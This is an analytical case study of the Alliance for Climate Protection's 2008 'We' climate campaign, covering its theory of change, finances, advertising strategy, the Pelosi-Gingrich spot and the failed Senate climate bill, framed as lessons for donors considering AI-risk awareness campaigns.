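# Al Gore's $300 million "We" climate campaign and its lessons for donors funding AI risk awareness

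## The campaign and the climate bill it was meant to help

The We campaign was an advertising and recruitment drive about climate change that the Alliance for Climate Protection launched in the United States in the spring of 2008. Former vice president Al Gore had founded the Alliance, a nonprofit, in 2006. It wanted to build enough public demand for action on global warming that Congress would legislate. The House of Representatives passed a climate bill in June 2009, but the Senate gave up on its own version about thirteen months later. The case also interests wealthy donors who are considering public campaigns about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI systems cause severe or irreversible harm, including human extinction. These donors would face many of the same decisions as the Alliance.

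Gore announced the campaign on 30 March 2008 in an interview on the television programme "60 Minutes". CBS News' *Gore Launches $300 Million Campaign* reported a plan to spend $300 million over three years and sign up more than 10 million activists. The Alliance already had over a million email addresses. The first advertisements ran that Wednesday on network television, including during entertainment shows such as "American Idol". The agency behind them was best known for advertising Geico car insurance. The Washington Post, in a passage that HuffPost reprinted, ranked the effort among the most ambitious and costly public advocacy campaigns in American history. The Alliance eventually spent far less than it had announced.

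Gore had lost the 2000 presidential election after a Supreme Court ruling and had since become the country's best-known climate advocate. His documentary, "An Inconvenient Truth", had won an Oscar, and he had shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize. Cathy Zoi, who had led a similar effort in Australia, was the Alliance's chief executive at the launch.

### Four links from advertisement to law

Gore started from a gap between what Americans believed and what they cared about. In CBS News' *Al Gore's New Campaign*, the correspondent Lesley Stahl noted that 70 percent of Americans thought global warming was a big problem but ranked it near the very bottom of their top 25 concerns. The issue lacked salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they judge politicians, as distinct from which side they favour. A senator can safely disappoint a majority that agrees with the advocates but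 votes on other issues.

Officials in both parties would stay "timid", Gore told The Washington Post in remarks that The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gore Starts $300-Million Advocacy Campaign* (2008) carried, until the public felt more urgency. Once politicians heard the public calling for change, they would listen, he said in a statement that Inter Press Service quoted. Laid out in order, the reasoning has four links:

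1. Advertisements raise the public's sense of urgency.
2. Urgency becomes pressure, as people sign up, call, write and vote on the issue.
3. Pressure moves legislators.
4. Legislators pass a law.

Later sections test each link. All four must hold for the campaign money to lead to a law, which is a demanding condition even when each link looks sound by itself. If, for illustration, each link had an independent 70 percent chance of holding, all four would hold about 24 percent of the time.

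For the first link, the Alliance relied heavily on paid media, meaning advertising that a campaign buys, as opposed to news coverage it attracts. Columbia Journalism Review complained that reporters had covered the launch by rewriting the press release, and called their articles "free advertising for an advertisement". Zoi believed that most of the country was open to persuasion. According to Grist, an environmental news site, the Alliance's research had found that only about 18 percent of Americans opposed climate action on ideological grounds. Another 9 or 10 percent were already activists, and about 35 percent were taking small steps without understanding the subject well. Zoi described the rest, somewhat more than a third, as "fearful and confused".

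The second link depended on volunteers and partner groups as much as on airtime. Gore had trained nearly 2,000 volunteers to give his climate slideshow in their communities, and the Alliance was recruiting partners with large memberships, including the Girl Scouts and the United Steelworkers union. An organiser told CBS News that, with luck, encouragement would come from friends and neighbours instead of famous people.

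Zoi's targets were for 70 percent of the public to understand that the problem was urgent and could be solved, and for climate to become a top-three voting issue. Those targets and the 10 million recruits measure the first two links, but not votes in Congress.

The Alliance was vaguest about the law itself. It denied that the campaign was about supporting a particular bill and spoke instead of a "cultural shift" in its list of frequently asked questions, which is attached to Judicial Watch's *Complaint against Rep. Nancy Pelosi and the Alliance for Climate Protection* (2008). Zoi told Grist and other bloggers that a push for specific policies would come later. She mentioned a mandatory cap on carbon, a large increase in funding for renewable energy, and a halt to new coal plants that did not capture their emissions. She said public understanding in Australia had grown faster than her side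 expected, which left time to turn to policy before an election, but she did not know whether the same would happen in the United States.

Waiting made some sense. The organisers were looking ahead to the president and Congress that Americans would elect in November 2008, and all three remaining presidential candidates already backed mandatory limits on emissions. John McCain favoured a 60 percent cut from 1990 levels by 2050, while Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton favoured 80 percent. Gore, who wanted 90 percent, said in an interview excerpted by Columbia Journalism Review that what followed the election would depend on winning "enough hearts and minds". The bill that the campaign eventually tried to help did not yet exist when the first advertisement ran.

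### How cap-and-trade works

That bill, like its main predecessors, relied on cap-and-trade, in which the government limits total emissions, issues permits up to that limit, and lets companies buy and sell them. Each permit usually covers one ton of carbon dioxide, and a company must hand in enough permits to cover its emissions.

The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions' *Cap and Trade* gives an example with two companies. A power plant emits 500 tons a year and a manufacturer emits 400, and the government wants to reduce their combined emissions from 900 tons to 600. Cuts cost more for the power plant, at $2,000 for the first 100 tons and $3,000 for the second 100. The manufacturer would spend $1,000 on its first 100 tons and $1,500 on its second.

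If a regulator orders each company to cut its emissions to 300 tons, the power plant must cut 200 tons and the manufacturer 100. Under cap-and-trade, each company instead receives 300 permits, which it can trade. The manufacturer could cut 200 tons and sell its 100 spare permits to the power plant for, say, $2,500.

| | Power plant | Manufacturer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if each must reach 300 tons | $5,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 |
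| Cost of cuts with trading | $2,000 | $2,500 | $4,500 |
| Payment for 100 permits | pays $2,500 | receives $2,500 | $0 |
| Net cost with trading | $4,500 | $0 | $4,500 |

Emissions come to 600 tons either way, but trading lowers the average cost of a cut from $20 a ton to $15. The extra cut costs the manufacturer $1,500, while the power plant avoids spending $3,000, so any price between those amounts for the 100 permits would leave both companies better off than the direct order.

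The politics in this example comes from deciding who gets the permits at the start. The government can give them away or auction them, and the choice generally does not change the total cut in emissions. But it does change who pays, so legislators can bargain over it and companies have a strong reason to take part in the negotiations.

The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) was a coalition of companies and environmental groups that negotiated a cap-and-trade plan among themselves before Congress took it up. It formed in 2007 and had 32 members by the end of 2008, according to *The Too Polite Revolution* (Bartosiewicz and Miley, 2013), a history of the climate bill that the Rockefeller Family Fund commissioned. Its members included electric utilities, oil refiners, carmakers, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council. The companies expected a law soon and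 wanted to help shape it. They also hoped to keep the Environmental Protection Agency from regulating their emissions directly. Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection did not belong to USCAP but supported its efforts to cap carbon.

### Why 51 senators were not enough

A bill needs a simple majority in the House. In the Senate, it usually has to survive the filibuster, which lets a minority block a bill by prolonging debate. Ending debate requires a separate vote, called cloture. Since 1975, according to the U.S. Senate's *About Filibusters and Cloture*, cloture has required the votes of three-fifths of all sworn senators, or 60 when all 100 seats are filled. Because the threshold is based on all sworn senators, not just those present, an absence hurts a bill as much as a vote against cloture.

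The Lieberman-Warner Climate Security Act, a cap-and-trade bill, was blocked by this rule nine weeks after the We campaign's first advertisement. On 6 June 2008, 48 senators voted to end debate, 36 voted against and 16 were absent (Congressional Record, 2008). Six of the absent senators stated for the record that they would have voted yes, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Global Warming*. Their votes would have brought the total to 54, a majority of the Senate but six short of the 60 needed. The vote came too early to be a fair test of a three-year campaign, but it gives a rough baseline for the third link. To get from 54 votes to 60, the Alliance needed to win over particular senators, and rising concern across the country would help only so far as it reached them.

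### What each kind of nonprofit may do

American tax law also limited how directly the Alliance could ask for a bill. It began as a 501(c)(3), a type of nonprofit that can receive tax-deductible gifts but may do only a little lobbying. Bartosiewicz and Miley explain that lobbying includes "grassroots lobbying", in which a group encourages the public to contact officials to support or oppose legislation. An advertisement that calls for climate action in general is therefore legally safer than one that tells viewers to phone their senator about a named bill.

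The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* describes a test, open to most charities, that lets a small organisation spend up to 20 percent of its budget on lobbying. The share shrinks as the budget grows, and the allowance stops at $1 million a year once spending passes $17 million. The We campaign's announced budget averaged $100 million a year, so under this test an organisation of that size could have spent about 1 percent of its budget on lobbying. An organisation that exceeds its limit in one year pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and one that lobbies excessively over a four-year period can lose its tax exemption.

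A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby freely, and the IRS allows lobbying to be its only activity. But gifts to it are generally not deductible as charitable contributions, according to the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*. Many advocacy groups keep both a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4), and the Alliance later did so by adding an affiliate called the Climate Protection Action Fund.

The two categories also face different rules on elections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025), a 501(c)(3) may not take part in election campaigns at all, while a 501(c)(4) may if that is not its primary activity. Within two months of the launch, Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, asked the Federal Election Commission to investigate whether airing an Alliance advertisement that featured Nancy Pelosi,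 the Democratic Speaker of the House, was an illegal contribution to her campaign. Pelosi faced a primary election on 3 June 2008, and her spokesman denied any coordination.

### From the launch to the Senate's retreat

The main events fell in this order:

- 2006: Gore founds the Alliance for Climate Protection.
- 30 March 2008: Gore announces the We campaign. Its first advertisement runs on 2 April.
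- 6 June 2008: Lieberman-Warner stalls in the Senate with 48 votes.
- 17 July 2008: Gore gives a speech in Washington, billed in the National Wildlife Federation's *Al Gore To Speak On National Challenge On Energy And Climate* (2008) as a national challenge, and calls for entirely clean electricity within ten years. Late in the year the Alliance takes up that goal in a follow-on campaign, Repower America, which goes on to promote the House climate bill. Maggie Fox later succeeds Zoi as chief executive.
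- 26 June 2009: The House passes the American Clean Energy and Security Act, known as Waxman-Markey after its two Democratic sponsors, by 219 votes to 212.
- 22 July 2010: Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, drops the comprehensive energy and climate bill.
- July 2011: The Alliance takes a new name, the Climate Reality Project.

The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009, as roll call 477 in the official list of votes, the Clerk of the House's *Roll 400*. Some later accounts give the date as 29 June, but the list shows no further recorded vote of any kind until 7 July.

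Waxman-Markey would have cut emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below it by 2050, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy*. The House passed the bill 219 to 212, so it would have failed if four supporters had switched sides. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* lists 211 Democrats and 8 Republicans in favour, and 44 Democrats and 168 Republicans against.

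The Senate never voted on a companion bill. Its lead sponsor, Democrat John Kerry, and his colleagues tried for more than a year to find 60 votes but fell short, even for a narrower plan to limit emissions only from electric utilities, according to CBS News' *Comprehensive Energy Bill Dies in Senate*. Reid said no Republican would work with the Democrats on the legislation. Some Democrats from coal-producing states were also uneasy, PBS NewsHour's *Democrats Say They Don't Have Votes for Comprehensive Energy Bill* (2010) reported. Reid turned to a smaller package on oil spills, conservation and vehicle fuel efficiency, and described the larger effort as postponed. Gore urged the president to lead and the Senate to keep the issue a priority for the rest of that Congress.

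## Raising and spending the money

When Gore announced the We campaign, private contributors had donated or committed half of the $300 million, he told The Washington Post in an interview that HuffPost excerpted. Some of that half had probably been pledged but not yet paid, and the Alliance still had to find donors for the rest.

Four sums are easy to confuse: what Gore announced, what the Alliance raised, what it spent in total, and what it spent on advertising. From 2008 through 2010, the Alliance spent about $145 million in total, a little under half of the $300 million announced, and only part of that went to advertising.

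### The accounts from 2008 to 2010

*Clear Vision for the Next Decade of Public Debate* (Nisbet 2011) gives detailed accounts for the first two years. Nisbet, a communication scholar at American University, took the 2008 figures from the Alliance's tax return and got the 2009 figures from the Alliance itself. The Alliance took in $88.3 million and spent $66.8 million in 2008. In 2009 it took in $15.9 million and spent $40.6 million, covering the gap with money left over from the year before. Its lobbying arm, the Climate Protection Action Fund, spent $150,000 in 2008, then took in $11.1 million and spent $7.2 million in 2009. Together, the two bodies raised about $115 million over the two years and spent about as much.

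Nisbet had no figures for 2010, but tax filings show that year's spending. Civic Intelligence's *The Alliance for Climate Protection*, a profile that draws on IRS records, reports that the Alliance spent $25.7 million. Civic Intelligence's *Climate Reality Action Fund*, titled with the lobbying arm's later name, reports that the arm spent $5.0 million. The table combines the two organizations.

| | Raised | Spent in total | Spent on advertising | Total spending against the announced pace |
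|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $88.3 million | $67.0 million | no figure | 67% of $100 million |
| 2009 | $27.1 million | $47.8 million | $28 million to $34 million | 48% of $100 million |
| 2010 | no figure | $30.7 million | no figure | 31% of $100 million |
| Three years | no figure | $145.5 million | no figure | 48% of $300 million |

The total is approximate. If one body made grants to the other, the table includes that money twice. The 2009 figures may leave out some office and fundraising costs, because Nisbet describes them as spending on programmes. The campaign's three years also began in the spring of 2008, not in January. None of this could plausibly explain a gap of more than $150 million.

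Nisbet reports that the campaign spent $34 million on advertising in 2009, about a third of the announced yearly pace. Political Wire's *Gore's Shrinking Climate Change Movement* (2013) quotes BuzzFeed reporters whose review of the tax filings put the figure at $28 million. The lobbying arm might account for the $6 million difference, since its budget was large enough, but this is a guess. Even if everything the campaign spent in 2008 and 2010 had gone to advertising, its three-year advertising bill would have been about $132 million. The true figure was lower, because the same money also paid for staff, offices and recruitment.

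The Alliance's public statements implied higher spending than its accounts show. In May 2009 Maggie Fox, its chief executive, confirmed to Grist that the annual budget was still between $80 million and $100 million, by then split between advertising and field organisers. The political scientist Theda Skocpol later repeated that range. Gore told Grist in the same period that he had built the Alliance and his slideshow-training group into "multi-hundred-million-dollar" organisations. Actual spending in 2009, including the lobbying arm, was between 48 and 60 percent of the budget Fox confirmed. She may have been describing a budget she still hoped to fund. The accounts are therefore a better guide than the stated budget to what a campaign of this size costs or can achieve.

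The accounts also show that in 2009, the year of the House vote, only about 15 percent of the combined spending went through the lobbying arm, which was free of the tax limits on lobbying.

### Who gave, and what happened after the crash

The Alliance began in May 2006 with proceeds from "An Inconvenient Truth", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Al Gore Establishes Environmental Group* (2006). By the launch, Gore had contributed his earnings from the film and its companion book, his salary from the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, and several prizes, which HuffPost's excerpt put at more than $2.7 million altogether. The prize money included his Nobel award and 90 percent of an Israeli prize, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank. The film's distributor had also pledged 5 percent of its profits, and some of the money from the 2007 Live Earth concerts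 was to go to the campaign.

Gore's $2.7 million was a lot for one person to give, but it was less than 1 percent of the announced $300 million and about 2 percent of what the Alliance and its lobbying arm spent over the three years. Most of the rest came from people whose names the public does not know. People involved in the campaign said at the launch that the early money came mainly from anonymous benefactors, and a 501(c)(3) does not have to name its donors publicly. *Climate Reality Project*, a profile on the Capital Research Center's website InfluenceWatch, names four past institutional donors: George Soros's Open Society Institute, the Skoll Foundation, the Marisla Foundation and the Sumner Redstone Charitable Foundation. Nisbet, who examined 1,248 climate and energy grants that nine large foundations made between 2008 and 2010, also lists the Alliance among the main recipients.

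The financial crisis reached its worst point about six months after the launch. The Alliance's income then fell steeply, with the combined income of the two bodies dropping by 69 percent between 2008 and 2009. By contrast, donations to environmental and animal causes fell by only 0.7 percent in 2009 and rose by 2 percent after inflation in 2010, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Obama and the Environment in Need of a Climate Shift*.

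So the crash probably explains only part of the fall, and bookkeeping may explain some of the rest. Under standard American accounting rules, a charity records a firm multi-year pledge as income in the year the donor makes it, even if the cash arrives later. If the early benefactors promised money for all three years, recorded income would be unusually high in 2008 and unusually low in 2009, even if no donor had changed their mind. The campaign also had to compete with other groups for large gifts. In 2009, according to Nisbet, the Environmental Defense Fund received a multi-year gift of $48.5 million from an unnamed source, so at least one donor was still willing to give on that scale after the crash.

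The Alliance appears to have added little to its early support. From the start of 2008 to the end of 2010, the two bodies spent $145.5 million, and they finished with net assets of about $7 million. What they held at the start of 2008 and what they raised over the next three years must have totaled about $153 million. That is almost the same as the $150 million that Gore said donors had already given or committed by March 2008. Either the campaign raised very little new money after its launch, or the new money only replaced pledges that fell through.

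The bill's defeat hurt the lobbying arm more than the charity. In 2011 the Alliance raised $19.2 million, according to ProPublica's *The Alliance For Climate Protection*. The lobbying arm took in $59,504 that year, according to ProPublica's *Climate Reality Action Fund*, and its spending fell to $95,381 from $5.0 million in 2010.

### The charge that Gore stood to profit

Gore's gifts did not satisfy critics who thought the campaign would make him richer. In the week of the launch, Matthew Vadum, an editor at the Capital Research Center, pointed to Generation Investment Management, a London company that Gore chaired and that invested in environmentally friendly businesses. Vadum wrote that the company had "considerable influence" over carbon-credit trading groups, and argued that Gore would be in a unique position to profit if the campaign persuaded Americans to support emissions trading.

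The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Climate-Change Campaign Questioned* (2008) reported that the company's spokesman, Richard Campbell, called this a "nonsense story". Campbell wrote that neither Gore nor anyone else on the company's board would make money from the growth of carbon trading.

Two years later, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Al Gore's Crony Capitalist Crusade* (2010) made the broader accusation that Gore was investing in companies that would benefit from global warming regulations, so he could give his film and prize money to the Alliance and still come out ahead. Campbell's earlier answer does not address this accusation. An investor who earns nothing from carbon trading can still own shares in, say, a wind-turbine maker that would win more orders under a cap on emissions. Giving away a salary from a venture capital firm also doesn't settle who keeps the gains on the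 firm's investments.

But having a financial interest in a law does not show that someone supports it for the money. Gore published "Earth in the Balance", his book on the environmental crisis, in 1992, more than a decade before he helped found Generation. Someone who expects governments to limit emissions, and thinks they should, has reason to invest accordingly. The two think tanks that accused him were not neutral either. Nisbet places both on the side that opposed cap-and-trade or disputed the case for it.

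Fair or not, the charge was a problem for a campaign that needed Republican votes, because it shifted the argument from the policy to Gore's finances. Publishing a list of his holdings, or committing to give away any gains from climate legislation, would have answered it better than a denial limited to carbon trading.

### How much advertising the money bought

The United States had roughly 230 million adults in 2009. Nisbet's figure of $34 million for advertising comes to about 15 cents per adult, compared with 43 cents at the announced pace of $100 million a year. At an illustrative price of $20 to show an advertisement to a thousand people, $34 million would buy about seven viewings per adult over the year, and the announced budget would have bought about 22.

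The Alliance did not need to spread its advertising evenly. Zoi said at the launch that she wanted to recruit "influentials", by which she meant people who talk to five times as many others in a day as a typical person does. The same budget would have paid for about 70 viewings per person if the ads had targeted only a tenth of adults. Targeting influentials is a better use of the money only if the campaign can find them and they pass the message on.

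John Murry, a marketing professor at the University of Iowa who had studied public service advertising, thought even the announced sum was too small and said the media budget should be ten times as high. He pointed out that Coca-Cola and Pepsi spent over a billion dollars a year promoting soft drinks, while Gore hoped to change people's lifestyles for $100 million.

The comparison is partly fair, but it doesn't justify a number as precise as ten. Soft-drink companies pay for advertising out of the sales it brings in, so their budgets depend on what is profitable and are a poor guide to what it takes to change someone's mind. Each company also spends part of its budget cancelling out its rival's advertising. Both need customers around the world to keep choosing their product, while the Alliance mainly wanted one law from one legislature, not changes in how people lived.

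An election campaign is a closer match because it also tries to persuade American voters by a deadline. John McCain spent $335 million on the 2008 general election, by Nisbet's figures. Murry's billion dollars a year would have been about three times that amount. Over three years, the Alliance and its lobbying arm spent less than half as much as McCain. Murry was therefore probably right that the budget was small for trying to shift opinion across a whole country. McCain lost, though, so matching his spending would not have guaranteed success.

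The Alliance had promised to recruit 10 million people. Nisbet puts its membership at 2.5 million at the end of 2009, though being a member meant little more than being on its mailing list. Two years of spending came to $46 per member, compared with $30 in the original plan of $300 million for 10 million activists. Since the Alliance already had more than a million email addresses at the launch, each additional name cost more, roughly $77. The list was also growing slowly by the end of 2009, having already reached 2.3 million in May, according to Grist.

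These figures don't measure the cost of persuading someone. Many of the people who signed up must have been worried about the climate already, and some would have joined a similar list without seeing an advertisement. Others may have been persuaded by the television advertisements but never visited the website. The money also paid for work unrelated to recruitment, such as organising in congressional districts. To find the cost of persuasion, the Alliance would have needed to compare people who saw the advertisements with similar people who did not. The cost per member is useful mainly as a rough guide for budgeting a campaign that would build a large list through national advertising.

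### The price of announcing money not yet in hand

The journalist Eric Pooley, whose history of the climate fight Nisbet draws on, reported that after Gore's announcement, the coal industry's main advocacy coalition used his presumed $100 million a year to raise more money from its own members. The group, the American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity, put the money towards a larger advertising budget, and spent $31 million on advertising in 2009.

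The coal companies had been told to expect an opponent with three times that much, but Gore's side spent at most $34 million, about the same as they did. Total spending was even closer, at $47.4 million for the coal coalition and $47.8 million for the Alliance and its lobbying arm. The coalition also had more freedom in how it used the money, because a trade association can lobby without the limits that apply to a charity.

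It is hard to know how much of the $31 million was due to the announcement. The companies faced a serious threat to their business and would have paid for a large campaign anyway. If the announcement prompted a quarter of the coalition's advertising, or about $8 million, Gore would have needed it to bring in at least $8 million in extra donations, or publicity worth as much, to break even for the year. This assumes that each dollar of coal advertising offset a dollar of Alliance advertising.

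The announcement did earn a "60 Minutes" interview and wide newspaper coverage, and it may also have reassured partner groups that the Alliance was serious. Gore had another reason to plan a large campaign. In 2007 he told the leaders of the main environmental groups that they were all competing for donors, and that their separate appeals were not helping to build "a truly mass movement". A single large campaign led by a well-known figure might have attracted people who would not give to yet another environmental group.

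But the money is the easiest of these benefits to check, and if the announcement was meant to attract the missing $150 million, it failed. The press coverage lasted for days, but the coal coalition could keep using the figure in its own appeals for as long as its members believed it.

Gore could have kept most of the publicity at less risk by announcing $150 million instead of a three-year total of $300 million. Half the money was apparently secured, and reporters would have covered a Nobel laureate launching a national campaign of that size. The lower figure would also have been close to what the Alliance eventually spent. A donor planning a similar launch could go further and announce only the first round of advertising, giving later totals once the money has arrived. Opponents would still respond to the advertisements, but they would be raising money to counter the campaign's actual size.

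## Choosing the message and the messengers

In 2007 the Alliance hired Geico's advertising agency, the Martin Agency. The agency beat three other finalists, according to Adweek, and Brian Hardwick, the Alliance's communications director, praised its "ability to connect with regular people". The campaign first appealed to national unity, then featured pairs of political opponents, and by 2009 was using workers to make an economic case for clean energy. Its best-known advertisement paired Nancy Pelosi with Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, who later called it the dumbest thing he had done.

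### The advertisements and where they ran

The actor William H. Macy narrated the opening spot, "Anthem". He told viewers that Americans had not waited for someone else to storm the beaches of Normandy, guarantee civil rights or put a man on the moon, and that they could not wait for someone else to solve the climate crisis (script quoted in Lobe, 2008, *Major Climate Campaign Hits U.S. Airwaves*). The spot ran several times on its first day, on programmes including "Good Morning America" and "Larry King Live", according to *Gore Launches Ambitious Advocacy Campaign on Climate* (Eilperin, 2008).

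Later in April the Alliance ran a series called "Unlikely Alliances", in which well-known opponents shared a couch. Al Sharpton, a liberal minister and civil rights activist, sat with Pat Robertson, a conservative Christian broadcaster, on the boardwalk at Virginia Beach. Pelosi and Gingrich sat in front of the Capitol. The Alliance also planned to pair the Dixie Chicks, a country group that had angered many fans by denouncing the Iraq war, with Toby Keith, a country star known for his patriotism. That spot probably never ran, since the Federal Election Commission's *First General Counsel's Report* (2009), which drew on the Alliance's records, names only the other two pairs as having agreed and been selected. In June the Alliance turned to ordinary liberals and conservatives, who held up signs with words such as "burgers" and "tofu" to show their differences, then agreed about the climate,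 according to the Center for Effective Government's *Grassroots Lobbying Campaign on Climate Bill Runs into FEC Rules*.

The Repower America spots no longer paired political opponents on a couch. Time magazine wrote in 2008 that some showed Americans from around the country building a wind turbine while a narrator called for clean electricity within ten years. Others used actors as ranchers, construction workers and car workers. In June 2009, with the House about to take up Waxman-Markey, a new spot featured a farmer who complained about borrowing money to buy oil from hostile dictators and asked why the country could not create well-paid jobs with its own clean energy. In the lines that Inside Climate News quoted in *Repower America Ad Asks, 'What Are We Waiting For?'*, he mentioned God and children but not a cap on emissions.

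The Alliance bought national airtime on broadcast and cable television. Its print ads ran in magazines as different as Ebony, Wired, Men's Health and Family Fun. It bought display ads on AOL and The Washington Post's website, and planned to spend 20 to 25 percent of its money on interactive advertising and social networking, according to Grist's *Urgency and solvability*.

Every advertisement sent people to one website, wecansolveit.org. Visitors could leave an email address, sign petitions, find local events or copy the commercials onto their own blogs. ClickZ's *Gore's 'We' Campaign to Pack Digital Wallop* reported that an "Action Center" suggested further steps, such as asking banks to consider the climate before financing coal plants. Hardwick expected television to lead people to search for the campaign, so the Alliance also bought search advertisements for the terms "Climate Change"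 and "Al Gore".

The election officials' report also gives the cost of a single advertisement, a figure that is rarely available. The Alliance spent $888,544 on the television version of the Pelosi and Gingrich spot and $251,352 on the print version, or about $1.14 million in total. That was 9.6 percent of the advertising bill for this phase of the campaign, so the full bill was roughly $12 million. At an illustrative price of $20 per thousand viewings, the television money would have bought about 44 million viewings, or one for every five American adults, and fewer after production costs. The spot's lasting fame therefore owes more to news coverage and later attacks on Gingrich than to the airtime the Alliance bought.

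### Urgent but solvable

Mark Williams, the Martin Agency's planning director for the campaign, thought most people already accepted that the threat was urgent. But he said in Wigder's *An Interview with Mark Williams, EVP/Partner at The Martin Agency* that a challenge this large could be "almost paralyzing". The agency therefore tried to add optimism without losing the urgency. Normandy, civil rights and the moon landing suited that purpose because each was a daunting task that Americans had completed.

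Nisbet (2009), in *Communicating Climate Change*, gave a similar reason for moving away from melting ice and flooded cities. He argued that frightening people tends to make them fatalistic unless they also hear what they can do, and that critics can easily dismiss the most dramatic predictions as alarmism. He thought the We campaign was trying to present climate change as a moral challenge that Americans shared and could meet.

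The historical comparisons could put off conservatives who distrusted Washington. The Normandy landings and the moon programme were enormous government projects, and the civil rights movement won federal laws that restricted what states and businesses could do. These conservatives might accept that climate change was serious and still dislike the kind of solution the examples implied. Gingrich wanted to rely on entrepreneurs and new technology instead of a larger government.

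The early spots also never explained how the country would solve the problem. They urged viewers to demand action, but the only specific thing viewers could do was visit the website. That may be enough to build an email list, but it gives people little reason to keep supporting a particular bill when an opponent tells them it will raise their electricity costs. Vox (2016) was skeptical of any such campaign, arguing that people judge climate change largely by their existing identities and commitments, which no communication campaign can easily change.

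### Reaching people who talk

Zoi told The New York Times, in *Gore Group Plans Ad Blitz on Global Warming* (2008), that the talkative "influentials" she wanted to recruit also "derive self-esteem from having new information". The advertisements were meant to give them something to talk about, so that their friends and colleagues would hear the message from someone they knew. Williams hoped that millions of influentials would start such conversations, including with policymakers.

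The unlikely pairs were well suited to this plan because people tend to tell each other about things like Sharpton and Robertson sharing a couch. But they might do so without mentioning emissions. The Alliance needed to know whether people were also passing on the climate message, which a count of viewers or website visits could not show.

Reaching talkative people was also in tension with reaching persuadable ones. The Alliance promised to reach Americans who might never have thought about climate change, and Nisbet approved of its use of daytime talk shows, entertainment programmes and leisure magazines, which reach people who avoid the news. However, the Pelosi and Gingrich spot ran about 300 times in the spring of 2008, almost entirely on the three cable news channels, according to an advertising monitor quoted in an exhibit to Judicial Watch's complaint. The Alliance brought it back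 on 6 May, a big night in the Democratic primaries, hoping to reach "political junkies" from both parties.

Political junkies talk about politics, but many have already chosen a side. They were also more likely than most viewers to have strong feelings about Pelosi and Gingrich. The Alliance was showing its appeal for bipartisanship to some of the people least likely to accept it.

### No bill and, at first, no villain

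The Alliance's published plan was to begin with unity, repeat that people must cross party lines, and only then discuss solutions. This order allowed people who disagreed about policy to appear in the same campaign, and it allowed public figures to take part without promising to support any law.

At the launch, a Grist writer asked Zoi when the campaign would have a Republican or a business leader shame the coal industry for trying to slow climate action. She said people did not yet understand the issues around coal. About six months later, a Repower America ad was much more confrontational. Its narrator blamed the country's "dirty and expensive energy" on oil companies that spent hundreds of millions of dollars to block clean alternatives.

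ABC refused to run that spot during its news programme "20/20" on 26 September 2008. The network objected to an image of the Capitol, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *ABC Declines Renewable Power Ad* (2008). A spokeswoman for the campaign called the objection "ridiculous" and said CNN, MSNBC and CBS had all run the advertisement. By 10 October, 186,297 people had used the campaign's website to send ABC a complaint.

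That was about 12 percent of the 1.5 million people the campaign claimed to have enlisted by then, a strong response to one appeal. Having an opponent probably helped, though we can't tell from the number whether people were angry at oil companies or at ABC. Most of those who wrote were probably existing supporters. Blaming oil companies gives a campaign's members a reason to act, but it makes it harder to recruit someone like Gingrich, who was by then campaigning for more drilling.

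### Gore's two roles

Gore chaired the Alliance and helped plan the campaign from start to finish, according to Williams, but the advertisements relied on other people's faces and voices. This made sense for an appeal across party lines, because Gore was a former Democratic presidential candidate. The Christian Science Monitor's *Gore launches climate change ad campaign* observed that his name alone annoyed many people who doubted climate change.

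The public still associated Gore with the campaign even though he stayed out of its commercials. In a 2009 Big Think post, *Gore's Brilliant "Wall" Advertising Strategy and His Back Stage*, Nisbet wrote that Gore's behind-the-scenes work on Repower America was excellent, and he praised its advertisements for showing a wide range of supporters. But he argued that each prominent public appearance by Gore, such as that week's Newsweek cover, made it easier for Americans to see climate change as a partisan issue and gave conservative commentators new material.

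Gore's prominence was already a problem at the launch. He introduced a campaign about unity himself on "60 Minutes", and its search advertisements invited people to "Stand with Al Gore". His opponents could also attack him cheaply. The Competitive Enterprise Institute had recently spent close to $35,000 on a television advertisement about his energy use, according to Eilperin. When Gingrich's rivals later attacked the couch spot, several described it as something Gingrich had done with or for Gore, although Gore never appears in it.

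Nisbet was probably right that Gore's fame weakened the nonpartisan message, but the campaign would not necessarily have done better without him. Gore attracted the early money and the press coverage, and he personally telephoned Pelosi and Gingrich to recruit them. A less famous chairman might have made the nonpartisan message more credible but failed to get the two of them to appear together in an advertisement. Gore could still have limited the damage by letting a Republican member of the Alliance's board, such as the former congressman Sherwood Boehlert, give the launch interviews, and by keeping his own name out of the search advertisements.

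### How Gingrich came to sit with Pelosi

Gore called both speakers on 11 February 2008. Pelosi agreed at once. Gingrich, who was promoting a book on "green conservatism", liked the idea but was less sure about Pelosi. Davis (2011) used emails and interviews to reconstruct what followed in *How Gingrich Landed on Love Seat With Pelosi*, written for Bloomberg News. About a month before filming, Gingrich wrote to Gore that appearing with Pelosi was "simply too problematic" and suggested John Kerry instead. His spokesman, Rick Tyler, told him the advertisement would be a political mistake, but Gingrich went ahead.

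The two sides then negotiated the wording. The Alliance wanted Gingrich to say that the country needed new laws, but his staff refused, according to one of Davis's sources. His staff also rejected "crisis" and "global warming" but accepted "climate change", which Tyler said seemed safe at the time. Pelosi's staff asked for more substance, and one of her aides wrote that Pelosi would not want Gingrich to call her "Nancy".

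Pelosi and Gingrich approved the final script on 2 April and filmed it the next day. They introduced themselves as a lifelong Democrat and a lifelong Republican, and Pelosi said that they did not always see eye to eye. Gingrich agreed, but said that "our country must take action to address climate change". Pelosi called for cleaner energy, and fast. Gingrich replied that if enough people demanded action from their leaders, they could "spark the innovation we need". Pelosi gave the website address and said that together they could do it.

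Gingrich had agreed to very little, because the script included no mention of an emissions cap or any other law. He could oppose every climate bill in Congress without contradicting it, as long as he favoured some other form of action.

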